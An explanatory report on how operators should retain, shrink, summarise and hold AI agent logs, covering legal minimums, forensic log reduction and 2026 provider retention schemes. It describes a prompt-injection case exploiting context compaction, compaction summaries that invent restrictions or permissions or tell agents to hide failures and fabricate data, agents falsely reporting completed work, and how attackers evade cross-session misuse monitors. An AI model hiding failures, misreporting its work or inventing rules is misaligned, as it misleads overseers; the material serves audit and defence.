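Sometimes the source data must be deleted before the log. If the principal deletes calendar entries after three months, keeping copies in a log for six months would defeat that limit. The CNIL advises leaving the source data out of the log and using pseudonyms that are hard to trace back to a person. Where that is impossible, software can automatically remove the expired data from the log and leave the rest intact.

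### Minimums in other laws

Many older rules cover a type of record regardless of who or what creates it. If an agent discusses a trade with a bank's client, for example, its messages may fall under rules written for human brokers.

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU, MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Investment firms' calls and electronic messages about client orders | 5 years, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
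| US, HIPAA Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.316 | Security documentation that health organisations must keep | 6 years |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Financial companies' audit trails for detecting and responding to cyberattacks | 3 years |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Financial companies' records for reconstructing material transactions | 5 years |
| India, CERT-In directions of April 2022 | Logs of all information technology systems | 180 days |
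| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months |

The types of record a rule covers matter as much as the period it sets. The HIPAA rule covers written policies and required records of actions and assessments, but it is debatable whether it covers every routine system log. A five-year rule for messages to clients doesn't require a bank to keep the agent's reasoning traces that long. Legislators and regulators also amend these rules, so an operator should check the current official text before relying on a period.

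### Setting the period for one agent

An operator can combine the minimum and the limit separately for each type of record. Let *L* be the longest legal minimum that covers the record, or zero if there is none. Let *P* be the longest time for which the operator can show that it needs the record. The retention period is then

*T* = the larger of *L* and *P*

unless another law sets a fixed maximum. If two laws can't both be satisfied, the operator needs a lawyer more than a formula.

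Suppose a French company uses an agent to screen job applications in 2028. The company would first find *L*. Because the agent is high-risk, *L* is six months for its event records. For reasoning traces, *L* is six months or zero, depending on how one reads Article 26(6). An engineer's debugging export has no minimum, provided the original log still exists.

The company then looks for purposes that would justify keeping the logs longer. Its complaint register shows that nearly all rejected applicants who complain do so within nine months, and that the event records are usually enough to answer them, so *P* is nine months for event records. The estimate of how late an operator discovers its agents' mistakes can serve as evidence in the same way. It isn't enough on its own, because a log may be worth keeping for the company and still intrude unjustifiably on the people in it.

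Next, the company should separate identity from content. Its event records can use an applicant number, with the list of names kept in another system that few people can open. The records can also point to a particular version of the CV in the recruitment system instead of copying it. They should still contain the few facts needed to answer a complaint, such as the outcome and the criteria the agent applied, in case the company deletes the CV first. Pseudonymised records are still personal data while anyone can reconnect them to a person, so they need a deletion date too. Reasoning traces are harder to separate because the model may repeat parts of the CV in them.

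The schedule might come out like this:

| Record | *L* | *P* | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records with applicant numbers | 6 months | 9 months, for complaints | 9 months |
| Reasoning traces | 0 or 6 months | 6 months, for investigating disputed rankings | 6 months |
| Debugging export | 0 | 2 weeks, until the engineer confirms the fix | 2 weeks |

Keeping reasoning traces for six months is justified only if the company investigates rankings that old. If its investigations never need a trace older than three months, *P* is three months, and the doubt about Article 26(6) returns.

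Finally, the company writes down its reasons for each retention period. A page per type of record is enough if it gives the purpose, the legal basis, the evidence for the period, the approver and the date of the next review. The CNIL also wants controllers to tell authorised users of a system what it logs about them and how long the logs are kept. If complaints later start arriving after eleven months, the company can change the period, but it should keep the old page because an auditor may ask why earlier records were deleted.

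## Shrink older records and replace some with summaries

Besides keeping a record whole or deleting it, an operator can make it smaller, which removes part of the cost of keeping it and usually part of its value. Some methods lose almost nothing, so an operator can use them on every log from the first day. Others lose a lot and make more sense once a log is old enough that an investigation is unlikely.

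### Storing repeated text once

If a log saves every model request in full, its size grows with the square of the number of turns, because each request repeats the earlier turns. A run of 200 turns at 2,000 tokens each would take 40.2 million tokens, or 161 MB at four bytes per token. Saving only what each turn added would take 0.4 million tokens, or 1.6 MB.

This loses nothing as long as the operator can still rebuild each request exactly, which is harder when a run is long. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents use *context compaction* when a run approaches that limit. The agent writes a summary of its work so far, and the runtime sends this summary in place of the earlier messages. An investigator who later rebuilt the requests by joining all the messages would include text that the model no longer had. The log therefore needs to record when each compaction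 happened, which messages it replaced and the text of the summary.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of how this could matter. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and is long enough to trigger compaction. The summary omits a limit the user had set. The agent then saves content from the page to its memory, and a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. Without a record of the compaction, the agent would seem to have had the user's limit in its context when it saved the content.

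Developers have begun to deal with this. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites two changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first, from August 2026, preserves review evidence across compaction. The second, from October, marks compaction summaries in review transcripts as the assistant's own text.

A more compact file format also saves space. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a format that replaces repeated file names with numbers and stores each name once in a table. Across five sets of operating-system logs, this made the files about 8 times smaller on average while keeping roughly the same information. Ordinary compression can shrink such files further.

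Neither method does much about leaks, because an intruder who copies the log still gets every sensitive passage once.

### Dropping entries that an investigation won't need

Operating systems can log every file that a program reads or writes, which often produces gigabytes per computer per day. Security researchers have therefore spent years looking for entries they can safely drop, and their work is the best-measured precedent for shrinking agent logs.

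The method that Hossain and colleagues developed works in four steps:

1. The software turns the log into a *dependence graph*. Each program, file or network connection is a point, and each event is an arrow in the direction that information flowed, with a time attached. If a program reads from a website and then saves a file, one arrow runs from the website to the program and another from the program to the file.
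2. The software works out which traces an investigator could make. An investigator usually starts from something suspicious and traces backward to find where the attack came from, then traces forward to find everything it could have affected. A path counts only if time runs forward along it, so a website that the program contacted after saving the file can't have influenced the file. For each pair of successive events on the path, this means *start(eᵢ) ≤ end(eᵢ₊₁)*.
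3. The software checks whether each new event could change the result of a trace. If a program reads file A and writes file B a thousand times in alternation, and nothing else changes A, the first read and the first write already show that B depends on A. The software can drop the other 1,998 events.
4. If another program writes to A, the software starts a new version of A in the graph. The next read then counts as new information.

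This version preserves *full dependence*, which means a trace from any point gives the same result as before. A looser version preserves only *source dependence*, the links to sources, which are points with no incoming arrows, such as websites and files that existed before logging began. The software keeps a list for each point of the sources that could have influenced it, and drops an event from *u* to *v* if *v*'s list already includes every source on *u*'s list.

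On average, the first version cut the number of events by a factor of 7 and the second by a factor of 9.2. Both versions drop only reads, writes and program loads, which usually make up more than 95% of events. They keep every entry about starting a program, deleting or renaming a file, or changing permissions.

In *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (2020), Michael, Mink and colleagues measured how much evidence such methods remove. They carried out six known attacks on test machines, marked the log entries on each attack's path and applied five reduction methods. The table shows the share of attack-specific events that each method kept. The size reductions come from a separate, larger set of logs.

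| Method | What it drops | Reduction in size | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving | Repeated reads or writes with nothing new in between | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about files and programs that no longer exist | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | Repeated file activity that fits a program's usual pattern | 65% | 100% |
| Full dependence | Events that don't change any trace | 85% | 7–94%, including source dependence |
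| Source dependence | Events that don't change a trace to or from a source | 91% | 7–94%, including full dependence |

The two dependence-preserving methods kept 17% or less in two of the six attacks. Hossain and colleagues proved that their method doesn't change the results of an investigation, but the two papers measured different things. The proof covers the questions that traces answer, and a backward trace can still reach the right website after most of the events along the way have gone. Without those events, the investigator may not be able to tell how often an intruder read a file or exactly when.

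The figures also have limits. Michael and colleagues rebuilt the older methods without the original code, and they designed both LogApprox and the measure on which it scored 100%. On a stricter measure that also counts ordinary activity, LogApprox kept at least 90% of the evidence in four attacks but only 36% in the worst case.

LogApprox's main design choice is still useful to copy. File activity made up 89% of the events, so the method abbreviates only file events and keeps every event about programs and network connections. For example, it can replace hundreds of similar file names in a browser's data folder with one pattern. It groups files only if their names are at least 70% similar and their paths differ by no more than one folder, which makes it hard for an intruder to create a pattern broad enough to hide an attack.

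Some of these rules would be unsafe for agent logs. An operating-system log records that a program wrote to a file but usually not what it wrote, so two writes can look redundant. But two emails from an agent to the same customer are not redundant, since one might confirm a refund and the other refuse it. Garbage collection could also remove evidence of a theft if an agent copied customer data into a temporary file, uploaded the file and then deleted it. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar risk with network connections, which disappear soon after use.

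Merging repeated reads that returned the same result is much safer. If an agent checks a calendar forty times and nothing changes, the log can store the calendar once with forty timestamps. Those timestamps are worth keeping. *Ellipsis* (2022), which replaces recurring sequences of events with templates, can rebuild the order of events within one task but not their exact times or their order relative to events in other tasks. That would be a serious loss in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where investigators had to work out which agent influenced which.

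Newer research on agents deals more with which entries to read than which to delete. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) divides a trace into the actions and their outcomes, the agent's reasoning, and the data it exchanged with outside systems. Simple rules select suspicious actions, and a language model examines only those. The division would also suit a retention schedule, because the three parts differ in size and sensitivity. But nobody seems to have measured how much evidence an agent log loses when the operator shrinks one of these parts. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) finds a related gap in digital forensics, where most research has refined existing logs and little gives specific advice on what to log.

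### Removing content and keeping the outline

Dropping repeated entries from the scheduling agent's log still leaves the discharge note in it. To reduce the harm from a leak, an operator has to remove content that someone might later want to read.

| Method | What remains | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting secrets | The full text with placeholders for passwords and tokens | The secret itself, and whether two entries used the same one unless the placeholders are numbered |
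| Pseudonyms | The full text with codes in place of names | The person's identity, without the key |
| Sampling | A few complete logs | Everything about the other runs |
| Event records | The time, tool and outcome of every step | What the agent read, wrote or sent |

Secrets are the easiest case, since software can remove them before they reach the disk. *Soei* describes a filter that first discards every field not on an approved list for that type of event. It then replaces any remaining text that looks like a credential with a placeholder that gives its type. Finally, it replaces each file path with a *hash*, a code calculated from the original text, and stores the list that links codes to paths separately from the log. An operator could delete such a list earlier than the log, making the codes much harder to trace back.

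A hash still allows exact matches, but not searches for similar text. *ESAFE* (2021) gives the example of a network log that stores only a hash of the message a program sends to open an encrypted connection, so analysts can't compare the message with similar ones from known malware. Similarly, an operator that hashed web addresses could check whether an agent had visited a particular address, but couldn't look for addresses that imitate a bank's.

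Event records need a few fields to be useful on their own, including one for whether the action succeeded. In the *Soei* sessions, the agent requested 3,548 file changes, and 40 never succeeded. A record written at the start of each change would wrongly show those 40 as complete.

Another useful field is an identifier for each file. *Soei* found 24 pairs of sessions in which one reused a file from the other, typically more than a week later. Tracing the files found all 24 pairs, but searching for sessions that ran within ten minutes of each other found only 6. If an agent introduces a fault in one session and another session spreads it, the file identifier may be the only link between the two sessions.

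Sampling loses almost all such links. A random 5% sample of sessions would include both sessions in a linked pair only once in 400 cases. A sample that small is also unlikely to include a problem at all. Operators can best use it to check the quality of whatever they keep for the other sessions.

### Summaries written by a model

A language model can shorten a log by summarizing it. Anthropic has published two systems that do this on a large scale, and they keep very different information.

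Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that finds patterns across many conversations. It works in stages:

1. A model describes each conversation in a few attributes, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the group summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.
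5. Software arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which would have been hard to notice in any single conversation.

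Clio would have a serious drawback as a replacement for agent logs. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. A single agent that did something unusual would form a very small group, so Clio would remove the case an investigator wanted. Clio can show how people use an agent over several years, but replacing the log of one run requires a different kind of summary.

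Anthropic's other system comes closer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitored Claude after letting it operate a computer in October 2024. A model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred, covering what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. This can reveal problems such as a click farm, where each click looks harmless on its own.

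The combined report cites individual interactions, so a reviewer can check its claims against the original text. If an operator deletes the full logs and keeps only the reports, reviewers can no longer check a doubtful claim. Sumers and colleagues also apply the same access controls to summaries as to the originals, which is sensible because a summary can repeat a diagnosis from the original. A summary that someone can link to a person is still personal data, so it needs its own deletion date.

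US military security guidance treats summaries as an addition to the original records. STIG Viewer's *Virtual Machine Manager Security Requirements Guide* (2025) uses the term *audit reduction* for organising audit records into a summary that is more meaningful to analysts. An older requirement, in STIGAview's *SRG-OS-000353-GPOS-00141*, prohibits the operating system from altering the original content or time order of the records during audit reduction, because altered records are no longer usable for forensic analysis. An operator that deletes the originals after summarising them loses this safeguard.

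### What summaries leave out or invent

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared the summaries of individual interactions with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. Those are good results for a model from 2024, but Anthropic's own staff did the judging, and they tested only whether the summaries were good enough to identify harmful use. A summary can show that an agent wasn't helping with fraud and still omit the error message that explains why it gave a customer the wrong advice.

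Tests of agents' summaries of their own work give more reason for caution. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studied the summaries that agents write during context compaction, which often say what the agent may do next. One summary turned a rejected request into a nonexistent rule that such requests needed approval. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries and an invented permission in 0.1–1.3%. The true rates could be higher, because the readers examined only summaries flagged by a set of rules.

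The paper also reports a more serious problem that OpenAI found. Some compaction summaries from training runs contained instructions for the agent to hide failures or make up missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that changes to its training lowered the rate in later runs.

A summary that records a permission the user never gave would do particular harm in an archive. If it wrongly records that the user approved a purchase, and the full log no longer exists, the agent will appear to have acted properly. Approvals take up very little space, so an operator can easily keep the original records of them.

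An agent's final report is no better as a substitute for its log. *MCAIR* (2026) studies reports that falsely claim an agent completed its task. The *Soei* sessions contain a milder form of this problem. The agent marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and 186 of them had no test or other check between the edit and the mark. Some of that work may have been fine, but a summary based on the agent's own claims would not distinguish checked work from unchecked work.

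The operator should therefore have separate software or a separate model write the summary from the record of actions. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has a template that would adapt well, although it is meant for predicting how coding agents will score on tests. Each summary has four fields: the goal of the task, what the agent looked at, what it edited and the path it took. The model must describe only visible actions and edits, without guessing whether the work was correct or what the agent was thinking.

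### Questions that nobody had thought of yet

Even an accurate summary covers only what seemed important when somebody designed it. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed whether models had reached the internet in hacking tests that the company had believed were offline. A summary of an April run, written at the time, would probably have stated that the model attacked a fictional company's server and whether it found the hidden text. There would have been little reason to include the server's address, but without it nobody could have learned that the company was real.

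Open-ended instructions help with some unexpected problems. Sumers and colleagues told their model to flag clearly harmful behaviour even if it was not on the list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were unlisted. Those purchases looked dangerous in themselves, but in a hacking test, breaking into a server is the task, so the same instructions would probably not have helped.

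Adding a field for internet access would not have solved the problem in general either. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its test, and the problem was what the model did with it. A summary recording only that the model had access would have been correct but would not have shown the problem.

The best reply to this objection is to keep the tool calls and network events word for word and summarise only the rest. Investigators can then check the original actions when a new question comes up. Anthropic's wider search began with signs such as public web addresses, which normally appear in these records. LogApprox works on the same principle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which covers access control, similarly treats the tool call as the basic unit of analysis because that is where a model's plan becomes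 an action in the outside world.

This approach has two drawbacks. Tool calls can be sensitive, since they include the text of every email the agent sends, and nearly half of the *Soei* records with credential-like strings were arguments to tools. The operator would need to redact secrets and perhaps summarise long message bodies and file contents. Tool calls also show what the agent did much better than why it did it. Anthropic needed the full transcripts to re-run its models from chosen points and test explanations for their behaviour.

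Keeping a small random sample of full logs helps reviewers find gaps in the summaries. If a reviewer compares 300 summaries with their full logs and finds no serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions is probably below 1%. For an operator with 30,000 sessions a month, 300 logs is 1% of the monthly total. Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate how often a newly recognised type of event occurs in ordinary runs, but they can't use it to recover the details of an incident outside it.

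### When to switch from full logs to summaries

The earlier rule for choosing a retention period can be extended to a two-stage schedule, in which the operator replaces full logs with summaries at age *T₁* and deletes the summaries at age *T₂*. Here, a "summary" is everything the operator keeps from a log after *T₁*, including any tool calls kept word for word.

The number of problems *r*, the value of a full log *V*, the monthly carrying cost *c*, the mean delay *m* and the delay density *f* are the same as in the earlier rule. Two new quantities describe the summary:

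- *q* is the share of the full log's value that the summary keeps.
- *k* is the share of the full log's carrying cost that the summary keeps.

Suppose the batch is *T* months old. If the operator keeps the full logs for another short interval *dt* instead of switching to summaries, the expected extra benefit is *rV(1 − q) × f(T) × dt* and the extra cost is *c(1 − k) × dt*. The operator should switch when these are equal. With exponential delays, that gives

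*T₁ = m × ln(rV(1 − q) / (mc(1 − k)))*

After the switch, keeping the summaries for another short interval brings an expected benefit of *rVq × f(T) × dt* and costs *ck × dt*. Setting these equal gives

*T₂ = m × ln(rVq / (mck))*

The main example used a mean delay of 3 months, *r* = 0.02, *V* = $500,000 and *c* = $300. If a summary keeps 40% of the value at 5% of the cost, *T₁* is 3 × ln(6,000/855), or 5.8 months, and *T₂* is 3 × ln(4,000/45), or 13.5 months. The best single period was 7.2 months, so the operator would delete the full logs about six weeks before that point and keep the summaries until about six months after it.

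The summary stage makes sense only if *q* is larger than *k*. If a summary keeps 10% of the value but 15% of the cost, perhaps because it repeats all the names and diagnoses, the operator should delete the logs without summarizing them. Because *k* is a share of the whole carrying cost, including the cost of leaks, a summary a thousandth the length of the log can still have a high *k* if it contains the most sensitive facts.

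The two schedules bring the same expected benefit, about $9,100 per batch. The difference is in the carrying cost, which falls from about $2,170 to $1,870. In general the saving is

*mc × [(1 − k) × ln((1 − k)/(1 − q)) − k × ln(q/k)]*

as long as the formula for *T₁* gives a positive number. The value of a full log doesn't appear in this expression, so summaries save no more for an operator with very valuable logs than for one with less valuable logs and the same carrying cost.

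The $300 saved per batch has to cover the cost of writing the summaries, which leaves one cent per session for a batch of 30,000. At the earlier rate of about 43 cents for a model to read one session, summarising the batch would cost nearly $13,000, more than forty times the saving. Clio's cost of about a twentieth of a cent per conversation would be affordable, but an agent's session is usually much longer than a chat.

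Most operators should therefore use ordinary software to extract the tool calls, outcomes and approvals, which costs almost nothing, and have a model summarise only the few sessions with unusual events. If a model already summarises every session for monitoring, the operator has already paid for the summaries and can keep them.

The records kept after such an extraction will be larger than a short summary but more useful. If they kept 60% of the value at 20% of the cost, the operator would switch to them at 5.1 months and delete them at 10.5. The saving would again be about $300, and the operator wouldn't have to pay for a model to read everything.

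### Measuring what a summary is worth

The least known input is *q*. The 40% in the example is an assumption, and the schedule depends heavily on it. The next table keeps the other numbers from the main example, with *k* at 5%.

| Share of value kept, *q* | Switch to summaries | Delete summaries | Saving per batch, before writing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 months | 9.3 months | $15 |
| 20% | 6.7 months | 11.4 months | $85 |
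| 40% | 5.8 months | 13.5 months | $300 |
| 60% | 4.6 months | 14.7 months | $630 |
| 80% | 2.5 months | 15.5 months | $1,210 |

An operator with no evidence should start with a low figure, because guessing too high costs more than guessing too low. If the operator assumes 80% and the true figure is 20%, it deletes the full logs after 2.5 months and ends up about $1,300 per batch worse off than if it had never used summaries. If it assumes 20% and the true figure is 80%, it still gains about $590.

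The most direct way to get evidence is to repeat past investigations using only the summaries:

1. Choose closed investigations for which the full logs still exist, perhaps because of a hold.
2. Write down the questions that each investigation had to answer and what the answers were worth, such as the notices to customers that the operator avoided.
3. Produce the summaries with the instructions that were in use before the incident. Instructions written afterwards would include the right details by hindsight.
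4. Give the summaries to someone who doesn't know the case, and compare that person's answers with the original ones.
5. Divide the value of the correct answers by the value of all the answers.

Suppose two past investigations each depended on one answer. In the first, worth $400,000, the summary shows which customer records the agent opened. In the second, worth $600,000, the summary omits the hidden instruction that misled the agent. Then *q* is 40%, although the summary was fully adequate in the first case and useless in the second. A wrong answer stated with confidence should count as negative if the operator would have acted on it.

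Few operators will have enough cases for a precise estimate. If 5 out of 12 equally valuable investigations succeed from summaries alone, the observed share is 42%, but the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 72%. As the share rises across that range, the best time to switch falls from 6.9 months to 3.6 months.

Artificial cases can increase the number of tests. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic test their after-the-fact monitoring with transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. An operator could similarly insert a known problem into copies of ordinary logs, summarise them and see whether an investigator can find and explain it. But whoever designs the cases will think of the same problems as whoever designed the summaries, so the success rate is likely to be too high.

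Real investigations can have a similar bias. The formulas use the same *q* however late a problem comes to light, but operators find expected problems sooner, and summaries are most likely to cover those. Summaries are used only after *T₁*, so the investigations that began latest are the best guide to *q*. If only 10% of those succeed from summaries, the table gives a saving of $15 per batch, which hardly justifies writing the summaries.

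## Decide who holds the records and who may read them

A retention period specifies only how long an operator keeps a log, so two operators can keep the same log for 30 days and expose it to different people. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* separates how long a company keeps the data sent to its AI service from where it stores the data and what it does with it.

Suppose an employee of a small firm uses the scheduling agent to arrange the visit to Dr. Rossi. If the model provider holds the log, some of its safety staff might read the discharge note, and a breach there could expose it along with many other customers' logs. If the firm holds the log, the provider's staff can't read it, but the firm's IT administrator can. The employee might well prefer that a stranger at the provider read the note rather than a colleague. The firm could also keep the log but encrypt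 it with a key that only one manager can use, so that the administrator can't read it.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about these choices for their most capable models, and both ended up changing what they offered.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its new top models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The change affected only organisations that had zero retention, because Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer. Automated systems check the data by default. By November the rule covered six models.

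It also applied to customers who used the models through a cloud company. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers could choose to have nothing stored, let AWS keep data for its own abuse checks, or let AWS share data with the model's developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only with sharing turned on. If Fable 5's safety filter declined a request and the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead, AWS didn't share that answer with Anthropic, so Anthropic's copy of a run could have gaps. AWS also gave the retention period as up to 30 days rather than at least 30, which matters to a customer that has promised to delete data by a certain date.

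Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report from August in which Anthropic called the rule unpopular and a risk to its business, but essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, regulated companies objected that they must notify their own customers, sign new contracts and go through more audits each time another company holds their sensitive data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. A shorter retention period would not have met either objection.

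### Why some misuse shows only across sessions

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and which security tools could detect it in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. Anthropic gives the further example of stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without seeing how an account's traffic differs from normal.

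A made-up example illustrates how much it can help to look at many requests together. Suppose 2% of ordinary requests contain a mildly suspicious sign, and 20% of an attacker's do. A filter that blocked every request with the sign would stop 2% of ordinary requests and let through 80% of the attacker's. Now suppose a monitor looks at 30 requests from each account and flags the account if at least four contain the sign. If the signs occur independently, it flags about 88% of attackers and 0.3% of ordinary accounts.

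The attacker can respond by spreading out the requests. If the 30 requests take 60 days and the monitor can look back only 30 days, it sees about 15 requests, and the chance of finding four signs among them is 35%. If the attacker divides the requests equally among three accounts that the monitor can't connect, the chance of flagging at least one account is 32%. What a monitor can find depends on both how far back the records go and which accounts they cover.

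In this example the monitor needs only a running count, not the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), makes the general point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information. But a count, like a summary, covers only the signs that somebody chose in advance, so the monitor can't look for a new pattern in last week's traffic without the text.

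### What the two companies built

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Under zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. When they detect a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

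OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can investigate in its own systems and appeal by sharing the relevant content with OpenAI. The quickest way for a wrongly flagged customer to clear itself may therefore be to hand over the text that the design was meant to keep private. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives.

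Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working with more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta on 23 November. It works in five steps:

1. Anthropic's systems transfer each prompt and response to storage in the customer's own cloud account and promptly delete their temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records can also include the model's reasoning.
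2. The customer controls the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs, but still has to keep the data for 30 days, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.
3. Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
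4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic gets an alert too, but no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

For customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

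Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, reads, writes and outgoing transfers. At the standard storage price used earlier, storing 30 days of the example's 1,000 daily sessions would cost about $1 a month, or perhaps closer to $50 if the system saves every request in full.

By the end of November, both designs were in use but incomplete. OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. Anthropic's beta was open only to eligible customers, and support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform the beta covered requests through the Messages API, the usual way software calls Claude. It did not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. An operator using that service would therefore need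 a separate arrangement for the records of those sessions.

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in their internal applications while they waited for the beta. Its filters for individual requests still ran, but for those customers Anthropic temporarily gave up the retention it had called essential in August.

### What "zero retention" leaves behind

OpenAI's developer documentation requires customers who combine zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage. "Zero" therefore refers only to what OpenAI keeps, and the customer's storage may still hold copies. Gogia observes that zero retention moves the burden of evidence to the customer.

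Even at OpenAI, the promise depends on which features the agent uses. The documentation lists several kinds of data that can remain while zero data retention is on:

| Data | How long OpenAI may keep it |
|---|---|
| Encrypted cache of processed prompts | Up to 24 hours |
| Responses that the model produces in the background | About 10 minutes |
| Stored conversations, and state from the agents service | Until somebody deletes them |
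| Document collections that an agent can search | Until 30 days after the customer deletes them |
| Images that a filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review, with no period given |

Outside services follow their own retention policies. If the scheduling agent sends Dr. Rossi's message to a translation service, a zero-retention contract with OpenAI doesn't cover that service's copy.

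OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Under Private Retention, it then keeps the content in encrypted logs on its infrastructure, and its staff don't read them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag. A principal that has promised its customers that no provider keeps their data should decide in advance how to respond to such a notice.

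Controlling the encryption keys also gives a customer less control over who reads the records than it seems to. In OpenAI's general key management system for enterprises, OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the content, and the customer's own key service manages a master key. In this kind of arrangement, the customer can make the stored data unreadable by withdrawing the master key. But as long as the provider's software has permission to decrypt the data, both the software and the model that answers the prompt work on readable text.

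OpenAI is testing another system, Private Inference, that processes prompts inside isolated hardware so that the company can't see them even during processing. In November it was in a closed alpha test with no date for a wider launch.

### The case for leaving records with the provider

Provider retention is most useful when the threat comes from the customer's own account. A customer that misuses a model, or an intruder who controls the customer's cloud account, can't delete a copy that the provider holds. The provider can also compare traffic from many customers, which can reveal an attacker who uses stolen logins at ten companies but does too little at any one of them to raise an alarm. When the provider learns of a new kind of attack, it can search all its customers' recent traffic at once. Its staff can also read a flagged conversation before accusing anybody.

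Thirty days is still too short for many investigations. Anthropic found its own models' earliest break-ins at least 85 days after they happened, so a principal can't rely on the provider's copy to explain old incidents. The provider also sees only what passes through its model. If an attacker uses a rival's model for half the work, or an agent's tool does something different from what it reports, the provider may not notice. Outside investigators who suspect the provider itself would have to ask it for the evidence.

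### The case for customer custody

Much of what these systems look for harms the customer first. A bank, for example, wants to know if somebody has stolen an employee's login or if its agent has broken into an internal database. Its security team can check whether the employee was on holiday or had permission to test that database, but the provider's staff can't easily do so. If it has a legal basis, the bank can also keep its own logs for longer than 30 days without giving another company a copy.

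The flags are useful only if somebody reads them, and most may be false. Suppose one of a company's 2,000 accounts belongs to an attacker. The monitor in the earlier example would flag about six ordinary accounts and, most of the time, the attacker's. Only around one flag in eight would be correct, and a team that has dismissed seven in a row may not look closely at the next. Anthropic would know it had sent an alert, but without the content it couldn't judge whether the customer was right to close the case. OpenAI can act on its signal alone, but it risks punishing an innocent customer.

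When customers hold the records, it is also easier to miss an attack that runs across several of them. Both companies emphasise patterns across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can combine text from different customers' stores. If it can't, the provider could still compare alerts, but it would miss activity too faint to trigger an alert at any single customer.

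An outside investigator would need the customer's cooperation, and even that might not be enough. Exame reports that Anthropic's system stores its safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, but Abdullahi describes the customer's team reviewing flagged transcripts. The team may have a special way to read those transcripts, or it may have to match their identifiers with its own logs. Until an operator has tried this with a real case, it should assume that the safety records can't replace its own full logs.

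### The case for keeping nothing at the provider

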